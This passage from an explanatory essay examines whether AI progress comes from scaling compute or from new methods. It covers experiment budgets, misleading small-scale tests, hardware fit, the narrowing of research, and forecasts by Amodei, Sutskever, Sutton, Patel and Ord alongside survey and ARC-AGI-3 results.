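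Barnett's totals leave out most of that confirmation, as well as every unpublished failed experiment. If a team tries nine similar ideas that fail for each one that works, the search uses ten times as much compute as the successful experiment. The compute behind published innovations also grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of 1.9 to 3.4, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that growth continued, the median innovation of this kind would take 10^24 FLOP in 2028, more than Chinchilla's entire training run.

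Another problem with using Barnett's list to explain researchers' choices is that it contains only methods that developers adopted. His data fit two explanations. Good ideas may usually take little compute to test, or developers may mostly adopt ideas that somebody could test with little compute, while those that needed more were never tested.

### An invented test budget

A simple calculation shows why the amount of compute a test needs matters. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute for testing, and every idea has a 5% chance of success.

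| Cost of testing one idea | Ideas tested | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 99% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |

The laboratory can expect five successes if it spends its whole budget on ideas that cost 1 unit each, but only 0.05 if it spends it on one idea that costs 100. For the two choices to be equally good on average, a success from the expensive idea would have to be worth 100 times as much as a success from a cheap one. Even then, a manager who has to show results this year would probably choose the cheap ideas, because at least one of them is almost certain to succeed.

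The factor of 100 is too high for real laboratories, partly because small tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose each test is right 80% of the time. Of 100 ideas, five are good and four of those pass, but so do 19 of the 95 bad ideas. The laboratory then needs a better test to find the four good ideas among the 23 that passed. If the better test is always right and takes 10 units, testing an idea takes 3.3 units on average. The 100 units then cover about 30 ideas and yield 1.2 successes, so the idea that takes more units to test has to bring only 24 times as much benefit if it succeeds.

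Small successes may also overlap. Five small improvements together can add much less than five times what one adds alone, as with the transformer ablations. A laboratory can also run out of small ideas to test. If it had only 20, each needing one unit, it would use 20 units, expect one success, and have 80 units left that it might as well use on something more ambitious. Sutskever thinks the industry is in roughly this position, with "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

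These corrections weaken the preference for cheap tests but don't remove it. To choose an expensive idea, a developer would still need a strong reason to think it was much more likely to succeed or much more valuable than the others.

### The investor's side

Companies also prefer to fund methods with predictable returns. Sutskever said in the same interview that companies love scaling pretraining because it offers "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". They can buy more chips and text and know that they will get something for them. If they ask their researchers to come up with something instead, they may get nothing.

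*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly says that developers spend heavily on compute because past investments in it reliably improved their systems. It adds that more compute lets researchers run more experiments. This further lowers the risk of investing in compute, because a company can use the chips for thousands of small tests or rent them out if the next large model disappoints, whereas money spent on a failed research project is harder to recover.

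The risk of scaling is low only in a technical sense. OpenAI soon decided to withdraw GPT-4.5 even though its test scores kept up with the trend. Researchers can't use a scaling law to forecast whether customers will pay for a better model or whether a competitor will find a cheaper way to produce one.

Sutskever also said that, as a side effect, scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and everyone started to do the same thing. He has an interest in this view, since his company has raised $3 billion on the promise of a different approach. But he also helped build the GPT models at OpenAI, so he saw from inside how a company chose scaling over other research.

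### Do many researchers choose this way?

The participant in the MIRI thread said that some engineers, "maybe many", choose approaches by how easily they scale. There is good testimony that some do. In *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, lecture slides from his time as a researcher at OpenAI, Jason Wei defines scaling as putting yourself in a situation where you move along a continuous axis and expect sustained improvement. He argues that such an axis lets a developer improve a model reliably, even if doing so is expensive. Without one, each improvement takes new ingenuity, and people want AI to do a great many tasks. He thinks this justifies "extreme investment" if the measure of improvement is general enough.

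According to Wei, this view didn't come naturally to all researchers. Before the transformer, a typical success was beating the previous best method on a fixed dataset by 5% with half the compute. Researchers liked to build in assumptions about the problem, and they got more credit for novelty than for the engineering needed to run the same method on more chips. Larger models also failed partway through training, and few people had the expertise to run them across many machines. In 2019 Sutton still thought the field as a whole had not learned his lesson. So the claim that researchers favour scalable methods describes the years since about 2020 much better than the decades before.

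Branwen gives a different reason to value compute, though as an outside commentator he can't report how laboratories make decisions. He thinks published papers make discoveries look like the result of deep insight when they owe much more to trial and error. A small change in a model's settings can decide whether an idea works. A researcher with only enough compute for a few attempts may give up on a good idea, while one with plenty can keep trying until a version works and then find out why. On this view, a researcher with a lot of compute can test which ideas will scale instead of relying on good judgement to predict it.

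These accounts come from very few people, and both Wei and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, the company best known for pursuing scale. Nobody appears to have published a survey asking AI researchers how they choose between methods, or how often they drop an idea because it would be too expensive to test. It is therefore a reasonable guess that many researchers favour methods that are easy to scale, but this has not been established.

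The spending figures are only indirect support. They show that companies spend a lot on work other than final training runs, but not how much of that work consists of small tests or why anyone chose them. Budgets also reflect what managers approve, so a researcher may well prefer a riskier idea but never get the chips to try it.

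## Which good methods can this preference miss?

A laboratory that favours easily scaled methods will sometimes reject one that would have performed better. Small tests can mislead, available chips suit some methods better than others, and a method that few people work on may never be tested properly. All of this has happened in AI research before. It is hard to know how many good methods developers are missing now, because they rarely train rejected methods at full size.

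### A lead that reverses

In the earlier example of a small test, the new method caught up within the range the developer tested. Suppose instead that method A's reducible loss is C^−0.05 and method B's is 1.1 × C^−0.06, where C is again compute relative to the smallest test. B's loss starts 10% higher but falls slightly faster. B catches up when C^0.01 = 1.1, so C is 1.1^100, or about 14,000 times the compute of the smallest test.

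| Compute | Method A | Method B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.100 | 10% worse |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.834 | 5% worse |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.3% worse |
| 1 million | 0.501 | 0.480 | 4% better |
| 100 million | 0.398 | 0.364 | 9% better |

A developer who tests methods A and B at 1 and 100 units of compute finds that A does better both times. But if one unit is 10^19 FLOP, a run of GPT-4's estimated size would use 2.5 million units. At that scale, B's loss would be 5% lower than A's, and A would need 2.8 times as much compute to match it.

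A careful developer might notice that B's deficit had halved and extrapolate, but the forecast would be very sensitive to measurement error. If the deficit at 100 were measured as 6% instead of 5%, the predicted crossing would move from 14,000 to about 140,000. At 4%, it would be about 2,500. The developer also can't observe reducible loss directly and has to subtract an estimate of the irreducible part from the total loss.

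That estimate is a serious weakness. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 runs, using models of 4 to 268 million parameters. The laws agreed well near the data but gave very different values for the irreducible loss, which eventually determines which of two extrapolated curves is lower.

They then tried to settle the old question of whether a transformer should rescale its internal numbers after each processing step, as in the original 2017 design, or before it, as in today's models. Researchers took nearly three years to agree on the answer. In an influential 2019 study, the newer arrangement did better in most settings, but the older one did better for translation with plenty of data.

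Lourie and colleagues reached the field's current answer, the newer arrangement, using models of at most 134 million parameters and about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model. The newer arrangement scaled better over the sizes they tested. When they extrapolated to larger sizes, the older one eventually overtook it if each was assumed to have its own irreducible loss, but never did if they were assumed to share one. The team chose the newer arrangement partly because the older one was harder to tune. That was sensible, but they already knew what the field had decided. Someone running the same tests in 2018 would have had less reason to be confident in the choice.

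More data can change a ranking too. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compares image networks by how closely their internal activity matches that of a primate's visual system. Networks with convolution built in matched fairly well even before training. More flexible designs needed much more data to reach the same level, but with enough data the differences largely disappeared.

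### A good method with bad settings

A new method can also lose a small-scale test because nobody has found the right learning rate for it. This is probably more common than crossing curves. Lourie and colleagues trained models with random combinations of settings and counted how many came close to the best result. At 4 million parameters only 7.9% did, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random combinations therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger.

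No scaling law was visible with 4 combinations of settings per size. One was visible with 64, and it was accurate with 256. The standard method has an advantage here because researchers have spent years finding settings for it.

Sometimes a good method can't scale until something else is invented. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), many optimisers can't keep lowering the loss as far as the data and network would allow, and developers could only really scale once they had Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of its adjustments. A network tested with an older optimiser might have looked unpromising even though the network itself was fine.

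### The opposite mistake

If B is the standard method and A is the new one, the same table describes a small gain that vanishes in a large run. This seems to have been the usual result in the best-known experiment on the subject. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models of ten designs, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. These are some of their pretraining losses:

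| Design | Tiny | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.23 | 2.16 | not trained |
| Switch Transformer | 2.01 | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.62 |

The plain transformer ranged from 16 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The Evolved Transformer, which a program designed by automated search, was slightly ahead at the smallest size and behind at the others. A transformer with a "mixture of softmaxes", a different way of calculating the final probabilities, stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 0.10 to 0.04 and its largest version needed about 75% more compute per pass through the network. The Performer replaces the transformer's most compute-intensive step with an approximation that needs less compute. Its loss fell by about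 3% from the Base size to the Large size, compared with 8% for the plain transformer.

The plain transformer improved fastest of all ten designs as FLOP increased, though it was rarely the best at any one size. Tay and colleagues concluded that using an unusual design for an expensive training run was risky, and that this might explain why the largest language models of the time had fairly plain designs.

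The last row of the table shows how that caution could rule out a good method. The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, was far ahead at the smallest size but behind at the largest, and its fitted slope was among the worst. Tay and colleagues warned readers not to trust the result at the largest size because they had scaled that version badly. They were right to warn readers, since later studies found that the advantage of mixtures of experts grows with compute, and Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, described earlier, also uses only a small part of its parameters at a time.

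Their other results may have similar problems. Every design used training settings taken from an earlier plain transformer, and each model trained for the same number of steps whatever its size. Designs that needed different settings would have looked worse than they were.

Developers are also more likely to discover that they adopted a method too early than that they wrongly rejected one. They usually notice a premature adoption in the next, larger run, but they don't run a rejected method again.

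### Methods that fit the chips

The results of small tests also depend on the hardware. Hooker (2020) calls it a "hardware lottery" when an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had the central training algorithm and a working convolutional network by 1989, but neural networks didn't become widely accepted until the 2010s. Ordinary processors (CPUs) were good at long sequences of varied instructions, but neural networks mostly need matrix multiplication, which consists of many simple steps that can run at the same time. GPUs, made for video games, happened to be good at this. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

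Matrix multiplication suits these chips because it reuses data. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids of numbers takes about 2 billion arithmetic steps, but the chip only has to move 3 million numbers in and out of memory, so it does almost 700 steps for each number it moves. A method that moves a lot of data and does little arithmetic on it leaves most of the chip idle.

Capsule networks, a design for recognising images, ran into this problem. In an ordinary network, each unit passes on a single number. A capsule passes on a list of numbers, mainly to later capsules whose outputs agree with it. The inventors hoped this would help with recognising rotated objects and how parts form wholes, which convolutional networks handle poorly.

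In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) describe trying to run convolutional capsule networks. The networks ran reasonably well on CPUs, but GPUs get their speed from kernels, short programs that engineers have tuned for a small set of common operations, and the capsule operation wasn't among them.

One way around this was to have a compiler write the kernel. In a test on an ordinary convolution, its kernel was still eight times too slow after an hour's search. Another compiler did beat a hand-tuned kernel after about 17 minutes, but a full network may need many kernels. The best solution was to build the capsule operation out of existing operations, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

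Comparing two methods by chip time instead of FLOP can reverse which one looks better. Suppose a new method needs a quarter as many FLOP as the old one, but the chip performs them at an eighth of the speed. The new method takes twice as much chip time, so a developer who pays for GPUs by the hour will think it is half as good.

Capsule networks may not have been very good. Hooker doesn't claim they were, and she admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Neural networks are better evidence that hardware can hold back a good method, because we know they worked once suitable chips arrived. Still, there must be other ideas that suited no existing chip and would have failed on any chip.

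*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it. This is difficult because new chips are expensive. Hooker estimated in 2020 that developing one costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, and a chip pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore prefer methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, which refines a whole passage instead of writing one token after another, but only as a possibility, not a measured effect.

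### Has AI research narrowed?

Once a method has the best chips, software and settings, it also attracts the most researchers. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) tested whether this had made the field less varied. They downloaded 1.84 million papers posted to the public archive arXiv up to August 2020 and picked out those on AI by category and vocabulary. A program grouped words that tend to appear together into 750 topics, and the team removed 193 that were too general or too hard to interpret.

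They measured diversity by how evenly papers were spread over topics, by how different the topics were from one another, and by both together. A simple version of the first measure is the chance that two random papers share a topic. This chance is 25% with four equally popular topics, but 73% if one topic has 85% of the papers and the other three have 5% each.

On the first and third measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stayed flat from 2017. The second measure mostly levelled off earlier. So the research stopped becoming more varied, but the main results don't show a clear decline. The data end more than two years before GPT-4, so they are a poor guide to how the success of language models affected the field.

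The team counted topics, which isn't quite the same as counting methods. If researchers in translation, medical imaging and robotics all switched to transformers, their methods would become more alike even if their topics stayed as varied as before.

In random samples of 1,000 papers, company research was less diverse than other research on every measure. The difference was less clear between individual organisations. Companies still tended to be narrower after adjusting for the number of papers each organisation had published, but on several measures this could have been chance. Google and Microsoft were among the narrowest organisations, along with MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, which suggests that research at leading universities is about as narrow as research at these companies.

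A field that has narrowed can still explore more alternatives than before if it has grown enough. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, half of them on the dominant method, and later publishes 10,000 a year, 80% of them on that method. The number of papers on everything else has risen from 500 to 2,000 a year.

Still, there is good reason to expect too little work on alternatives. Klinger and colleagues cite an economic model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers choose the dominant technology even though society would benefit if some of them worked on an alternative. For example, a laboratory might earn 10 units by improving the usual method, or try an alternative with a 5% chance of being worth 1,000. If competitors copy the alternative and the laboratory keeps only a tenth of its value, the expected value is 50 units for society but only 5 for the laboratory, which will sensibly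 choose the usual method.

### The gap in compute

Universities have more freedom to study methods with no immediate use, but they have far less compute. Klinger and colleagues cite work by Ahmed and Wahed, who described a "compute divide" separating companies and their elite partners from smaller institutions.

By the figures in earlier sections, OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, enough to buy 2.5 billion GPU-hours at $2 each. The public study of 25 text collections used about 820,000 GPU-hours, or about one three-thousandth of that. This compares a whole company with a single project, so it overstates the gap between institutions. But even the study's compute would cost about $1.6 million, which is probably more than most university groups can spend on one question.

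Lourie and colleagues' results are encouraging for those groups. Their smallest models each trained in under an hour on one GPU, so trying 256 combinations of settings at that size would cost about $500 at most. A university can therefore do a thorough first test of a new network design, but it would have to persuade a company to follow a promising result up to the size where curves like A and B would cross.

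### Are the gains from compute becoming less reliable?

Hooker has since argued that scaling itself is losing its value. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she questioned whether bigger is always better. In her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she writes that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. If she is right, a preference for scalable methods is becoming a worse guide every year.

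*The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) describes Hooker's evidence. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. Over two years of submissions to a public leaderboard for open models, small models regularly beat older, much larger ones. Hooker adds that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, and that it is unclear how well they predict performance on actual tasks.

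The leaderboard shows that model size is a bad measure of quality, but a smaller model can take more compute to train. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Chinchilla, which has nearly nine times as many parameters. The newer models also had better training text and methods. To show that compute itself now improves models less than it used to, Hooker would need old and new models trained with the same recipe at several levels of compute.

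Her point about tasks has better support. Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. This matters a lot to a developer who wants to know whether the next model will be good at law, but less to one who is choosing between two network designs. In the 2026 experiments on the transformer, models that were trained on the same text and reached the same loss scored about the same on several simple tasks, whichever arrangement they used. The developer can therefore compare losses first and check task scores later, as long as the training text stays the same.

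The results of 2026 partly support Hooker. By the rough estimates given earlier, MAI-Base-2 needed much less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5 to reach a lower loss, so compute is a poor guide to performance when methods and data differ. But OpenAI probably used several times GPT-4.5's compute to train GPT-6 Astra, so large training runs are continuing, though outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from compute.

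Hooker had similar doubts in 2020, when she wrote that extra parameters were bringing smaller and smaller returns in many areas. In one of her examples, almost doubling the parameters of an image network raised accuracy only from 78.8% to 80%, which cut errors by about 6%. That is close to the 5% drop in loss per doubling in the 2020 scaling laws for language models, though error and loss aren't strictly comparable. Developers built GPT-4 by continuing to pay for gains of that size. Small returns may still be worth having if a company can double its model many times.

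### Does scaling pay for new ideas?

Defenders of scaling can reply that more compute also supports exploration. OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 R&D compute budget on work other than final training runs, and cheaper compute lets researchers try more ideas of every kind.

Reasoning models are their best example. A company choosing methods by recent results in 2021 might well have dropped RL after the disappointments that followed OpenAI's Dota system. Yet RL led to o1 in 2024, on this view because scaling, the fashionable method, had by then produced good enough base models.

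But RL was never very unfashionable in companies. Klinger and colleagues found that company papers covered deep reinforcement learning more often than other papers did, in data ending in 2020. RL on reasoning also uses the same transformers and GPUs as pretraining, so a laboratory could try it without giving up anything it had built. The success of o1 is good evidence that large laboratories will explore new uses of what they have already scaled, but not that they would support a method that needs different chips or starts 10% behind existing ones.

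### What a rival company would have to show

Some investors are funding other approaches, such as the one Sutskever promises at Safe Superintelligence. Hooker co-founded the start-up Adaption Labs, according to *Bigger models will no longer be performant*, so she too has a business interest in arguing that scaling is fading. The money such companies raise shows what investors hope for, but it isn't evidence that the methods work.

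A small company could provide that evidence without building a frontier model. It could train its own method and a well-tuned transformer on the same text at three or more widely spaced sizes, then publish both curves and the number of settings it tried for each. Neither company appears to have published such a comparison.

A method that learned from less data would be especially valuable. Suppose it learned as much from one token as today's models learn from ten. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model of Chinchilla's size trained on the same text would have 27% less reducible loss, and it would need no more compute if each token took the same compute to process. To get the same reduction with ordinary methods, a developer would need about six times the compute and much more text.

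A good result on a small dataset wouldn't prove this, because building assumptions into a method is a well-known way to learn quickly from little data. The image networks with built-in convolution started ahead for this reason and lost most of their lead as the data grew. In fields where data will always be scarce, such as rare diseases, that early lead may be enough.

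## What do researchers and forecasters expect next?

Even the best-known critics of scaling mostly expect larger AI systems to keep improving. They doubt that scaling will produce a system that learns as flexibly as a person, and some expect progress to slow within a few years. Test scores rose sharply in 2026, but that doesn't settle the argument because developers changed scale and methods together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Forecasters have the same difficulty when they extend past trends into years when compute may grow more slowly.

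### Seven things to scale

Dario Amodei is among the most confident. In 2017 he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and he told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei*, the podcast interview from February 2026, that he still believes it. The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter little compared with about seven things:

- raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range
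- how long the model trains
- an objective that a developer can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal in RL
- two items, normalisation and conditioning, that keep the numbers inside the network stable during training

Amodei isn't claiming that compute alone is enough. Raw compute is only one of the seven factors, though longer training also adds to a run's total compute.

Amodei's list is broad enough to be hard to disprove. Most people would call RL on reasoning a new method, but he can count it as one more objective that scales. The list also doesn't clearly include network design, even though the transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. A developer who had kept the LSTM since 2017 and increased everything on the list would probably have a much worse model today.

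Patel also pointed out that companies now pay for RL environments, which are practice settings where a model learns to use a particular program, such as Excel or a web browser. A person can pick up a new program on the job, so he argued that the need for these environments suggests models lack something basic. Amodei answered that the aim is to give the model enough variety to generalise, not to teach it every skill separately. He had seen this happen in pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages, and when Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly continue the pattern.

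On this basis he gives a 90% chance that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He expects that in one or two years, AI systems will be able to do the whole job of programming. He is least sure about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He said Anthropic already sees skills carry over from checkable tasks to others, but he gave no figures. The step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 is a precedent, though only one, and the public evidence on how far RL carries over to new fields is still mixed.

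### Has an age of research returned?

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thought another age of research was now beginning, "just with big computers". Good pretraining text is finite, and although a hundredfold increase in scale would certainly make a difference, he didn't believe it would transform everything.

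Sutskever's main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people. A model may do very well on a hard programming test, yet introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second to have the better career, but thinks today's models resemble the first.

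Evolution may have prepared people to learn to see and move quickly, because our ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have helped in the same way, and people still learn them from little practice. Sutskever concluded that people have a better way of learning, which a machine could in principle use too. He allowed that copying it might take a lot of compute if neurons do more computation than we think.

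Three days after the interview, Sutskever wrote on X that current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing, as The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports. He was correcting the many people who had taken the interview to mean that scaling was over. A better score from a larger model is therefore not evidence against his view. To provide such evidence, a developer would have to show that a larger model also learns new skills from much less practice.

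Sutskever's division into ages is too neat, because research and scaling evidently went on together. RL on reasoning arrived in 2024, in the middle of his age of scaling, at a company that was spending billions on compute. He also declined to describe his own approach, so nobody outside his company can judge whether it would generalise better.

### Are language models the wrong base?

Richard Sutton goes further than Sutskever and has called large-scale pretraining a "dead end" for reaching superintelligence. He set out his own route to it in a lecture at MIT on 13 May 2026, according to the university's newspaper The Tech (2026).

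Sutton gave his reasons in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025. He thinks intelligence means achieving goals, and that a system learns to do this by acting and seeing what happens. A language model instead learns what a person would say in a given situation. If what happens next is unexpected, the model doesn't change, because its parameters stay fixed once training ends.

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says language models fit his bitter lesson in two ways. They showed how far a general method could go with enormous amounts of computation, but they also depend on human knowledge, and the supply of text is limited. He expects methods that learn from their own experience to overtake them, as self-play overtook human expertise in Go.

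Javed, Sutton's former student, thinks synthetic data wouldn't solve this because a person still has to decide which data would help. He gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Engineers would have to understand the problem before they could simulate it, but a drone could start learning from its own flights without waiting for them to do so. The interviewer replied that some self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation with good results. Javed answered that engineers had kept correcting those simulations by hand, and he wanted the system to do this itself.

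Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, also thinks the industry is heading for a dead end, but he puts more emphasis on the physical world. He wants designs that can better understand and reason about it, according to NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026). That doesn't necessarily mean abandoning the transformer, which engineers first developed for text but now also use for images, sound and robot control.

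Patel raised the best objection with Sutton himself. He argued that even if future systems learn mainly from experience, a language model may be a good place to start, because it already gets some answers right and RL can reward those. Models trained this way have reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Sutton answered, as in *The Bitter Lesson*, that starting from human knowledge could work in principle but had always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that researchers become too attached to that knowledge. He also thought mathematics was a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions without learning how the physical world behaves.

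The success of reasoning models since 2024 favours Patel's side on mathematics and programming. It is much weaker evidence about a robot or an assistant that has to keep learning for years. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such a system. They aim to run a trillion parameters on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses, but this goal is not evidence that their method works.

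### How much data does a person need?

Patel defends language models as a starting point but doubts they are close to human-like learning. He argues this most fully in a June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, *The data black hole at the center of AI*. If a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, they take in around 200 million by adulthood. The largest models train on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, which is right for 200 trillion tokens, but for 10 trillion it would be 50,000-fold.

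One explanation Patel considers for the gap is that evolution did some of our training in advance. But the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while a large model's parameters take up terabytes. He thinks evolution is more likely to have found good rules for learning than to have stored what a trained network knows. Advance training by evolution also wouldn't explain why a model that has finished pretraining still needs hundreds of experts to teach it one office skill.

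Patel estimates that including what people learn through their senses would raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the gap would shrink to between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. But blind and deaf people miss much of this information and are no less intelligent, so he doubts that sensory data accounts for the difference.

A larger model needs less text to reach the same loss, but the fitted scaling formulas don't suggest that size alone could close the gap between how much text models and people need. Using the constants published in 2022, Patel calculates that even infinitely many parameters would cut the text needed by a factor of only about ten. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a similar answer. Chinchilla's reducible loss was 0.157, of which 0.075 came from limited text and the rest from limited size. An infinitely large model would lose nothing to limited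 size, so it could reach the same loss with about a seventh of the text. That is still nearly 190 billion tokens, more than 900 times what Patel thinks a person hears and reads. The formula has never been tested anywhere near an infinite model.

The comparison may still understate how well models learn. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* pointed out that people mostly learn from their own attempts. They can look for the information they lack and get feedback on it, while a model in pretraining is trained on whatever text the developer chose. Some of the gap might therefore come from the choice of data rather than from how well the model learns from it. Amodei says that a trained model adapts well to new material within a long conversation, although he agrees that its need for so much training text is a puzzle.

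The inefficiency may not matter much commercially. A developer pays once to train a model and can then sell its skills in billions of sessions, so even very inefficient training can be profitable. Patel (2025) accepts this for common tasks. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. But another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist will have another small task next week. A person can learn each new method or task without a new training programme.

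Patel expects AI to take another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do. That would still put human-like AI within a decade or two, so he and Amodei disagree more about timing and method than about whether it will happen.

### Slower progress from 2027

Toby Ord expected only a small slowdown in 2026 but "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought developers could increase RL compute about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and then tenfold again, because GPT-4.5 had shown that they could afford a run ten times larger than usual. At the rate Epoch AI cited for early RL, tenfold every four months, both increases would take eight months.

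He also warned that a slowdown might not show up clearly in the best-known measures. METR's time horizons don't count the cost of running a model, so they can keep rising just because developers spend more on each answer. RL works best on tasks with checkable answers, and many benchmarks consist of such tasks, so progress on other work could be slower than the scores suggest.

Ord's forecast depends on how valuable extra capability is. If doubling the length of the tasks an AI can do only doubles its value, tripling the cost is a bad bargain. OpenAI argues that better models bring more use and more revenue, which pay for more compute. If value grows faster than cost, companies could keep spending for longer than Ord expects. A new method could also give them something else to scale. Ord was mostly predicting 2027 and later, so the results of 2026 can't show whether he was right.

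### What the surveys asked

The most widely quoted figure on expert opinion comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work.

The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents could skip topics, and just over 55% answered the section on reasoning. If the same share answered the question on AGI, the 76% is about 200 of roughly 260 people. A random sample of that size would give a fair estimate, but these respondents were members of the association's community who chose to take part.

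This group may also have been unusually sceptical of neural networks. Of those who answered the section on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they use explicit rules and logic. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, experts writing in the accompanying report thought that current designs struggled with long-term planning and could not learn continuously.

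"Current AI approaches" could mean pretraining alone or everything laboratories were doing at the time, including RL. The report came out in March 2025, only six months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, so respondents may have interpreted the phrase quite differently. Amodei and Sutskever could both have answered that pretraining alone was unlikely to be enough.

The Forecasting Research Institute later surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, about when AGI would arrive but not how. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and define it as a system that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also found that recent benchmark results suggest the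 median expert substantially underestimates progress. Respondents can give a late date because they expect compute to run short, because they think a new method is needed or because the definition is so strict, and the median doesn't separate these reasons.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, bears directly on whether language models can handle unfamiliar problems. It consists of small game-like environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the best result among leading models when the test was released. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard set-up.

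The result contradicts any prediction that systems built on language models would make no progress on such games, and it weakens the claim that these systems can't learn by acting and seeing what happens. But Sutton could reply that a model whose parameters stay the same loses whatever it worked out during a game once the game ends. Patel could ask how many similar games the developers had used for training. Sutskever had predicted continued improvement, so the result doesn't count against him.

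We also can't tell from the score whether scale or method produced the gain. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the foundation tested it with a second harness, the software that passes the game to the model and keeps track of what has happened. This harness used OpenAI's features for managing long histories, and the same model scored 99.9%, 37 points higher, without any further training.

Opus 4.6 and Astra come from different companies and differ in far more than their compute. To separate the causes, one developer would have to train models with an old and a new recipe, using both the old and the new amount of compute for each, and test all four with the same harness and token limit. If the model with the old recipe and more compute scored close to 60%, scaling would explain most of the gain. No laboratory appears to have published such a comparison for ARC-AGI-3.

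### What forecasts take for granted

Many forecasters extend a trend without addressing whether progress will come from scale or new methods. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, four more years at the rate from before April 2024 would add 32 points, while four years at the faster rate since then would add 60. The faster rate includes the one-off benefit of building up reinforcement learning from almost nothing, so a forecaster who extends it assumes that something equally useful will follow. That may be reasonable, since new methods have arrived before, but the forecast then includes more than the effect of compute.

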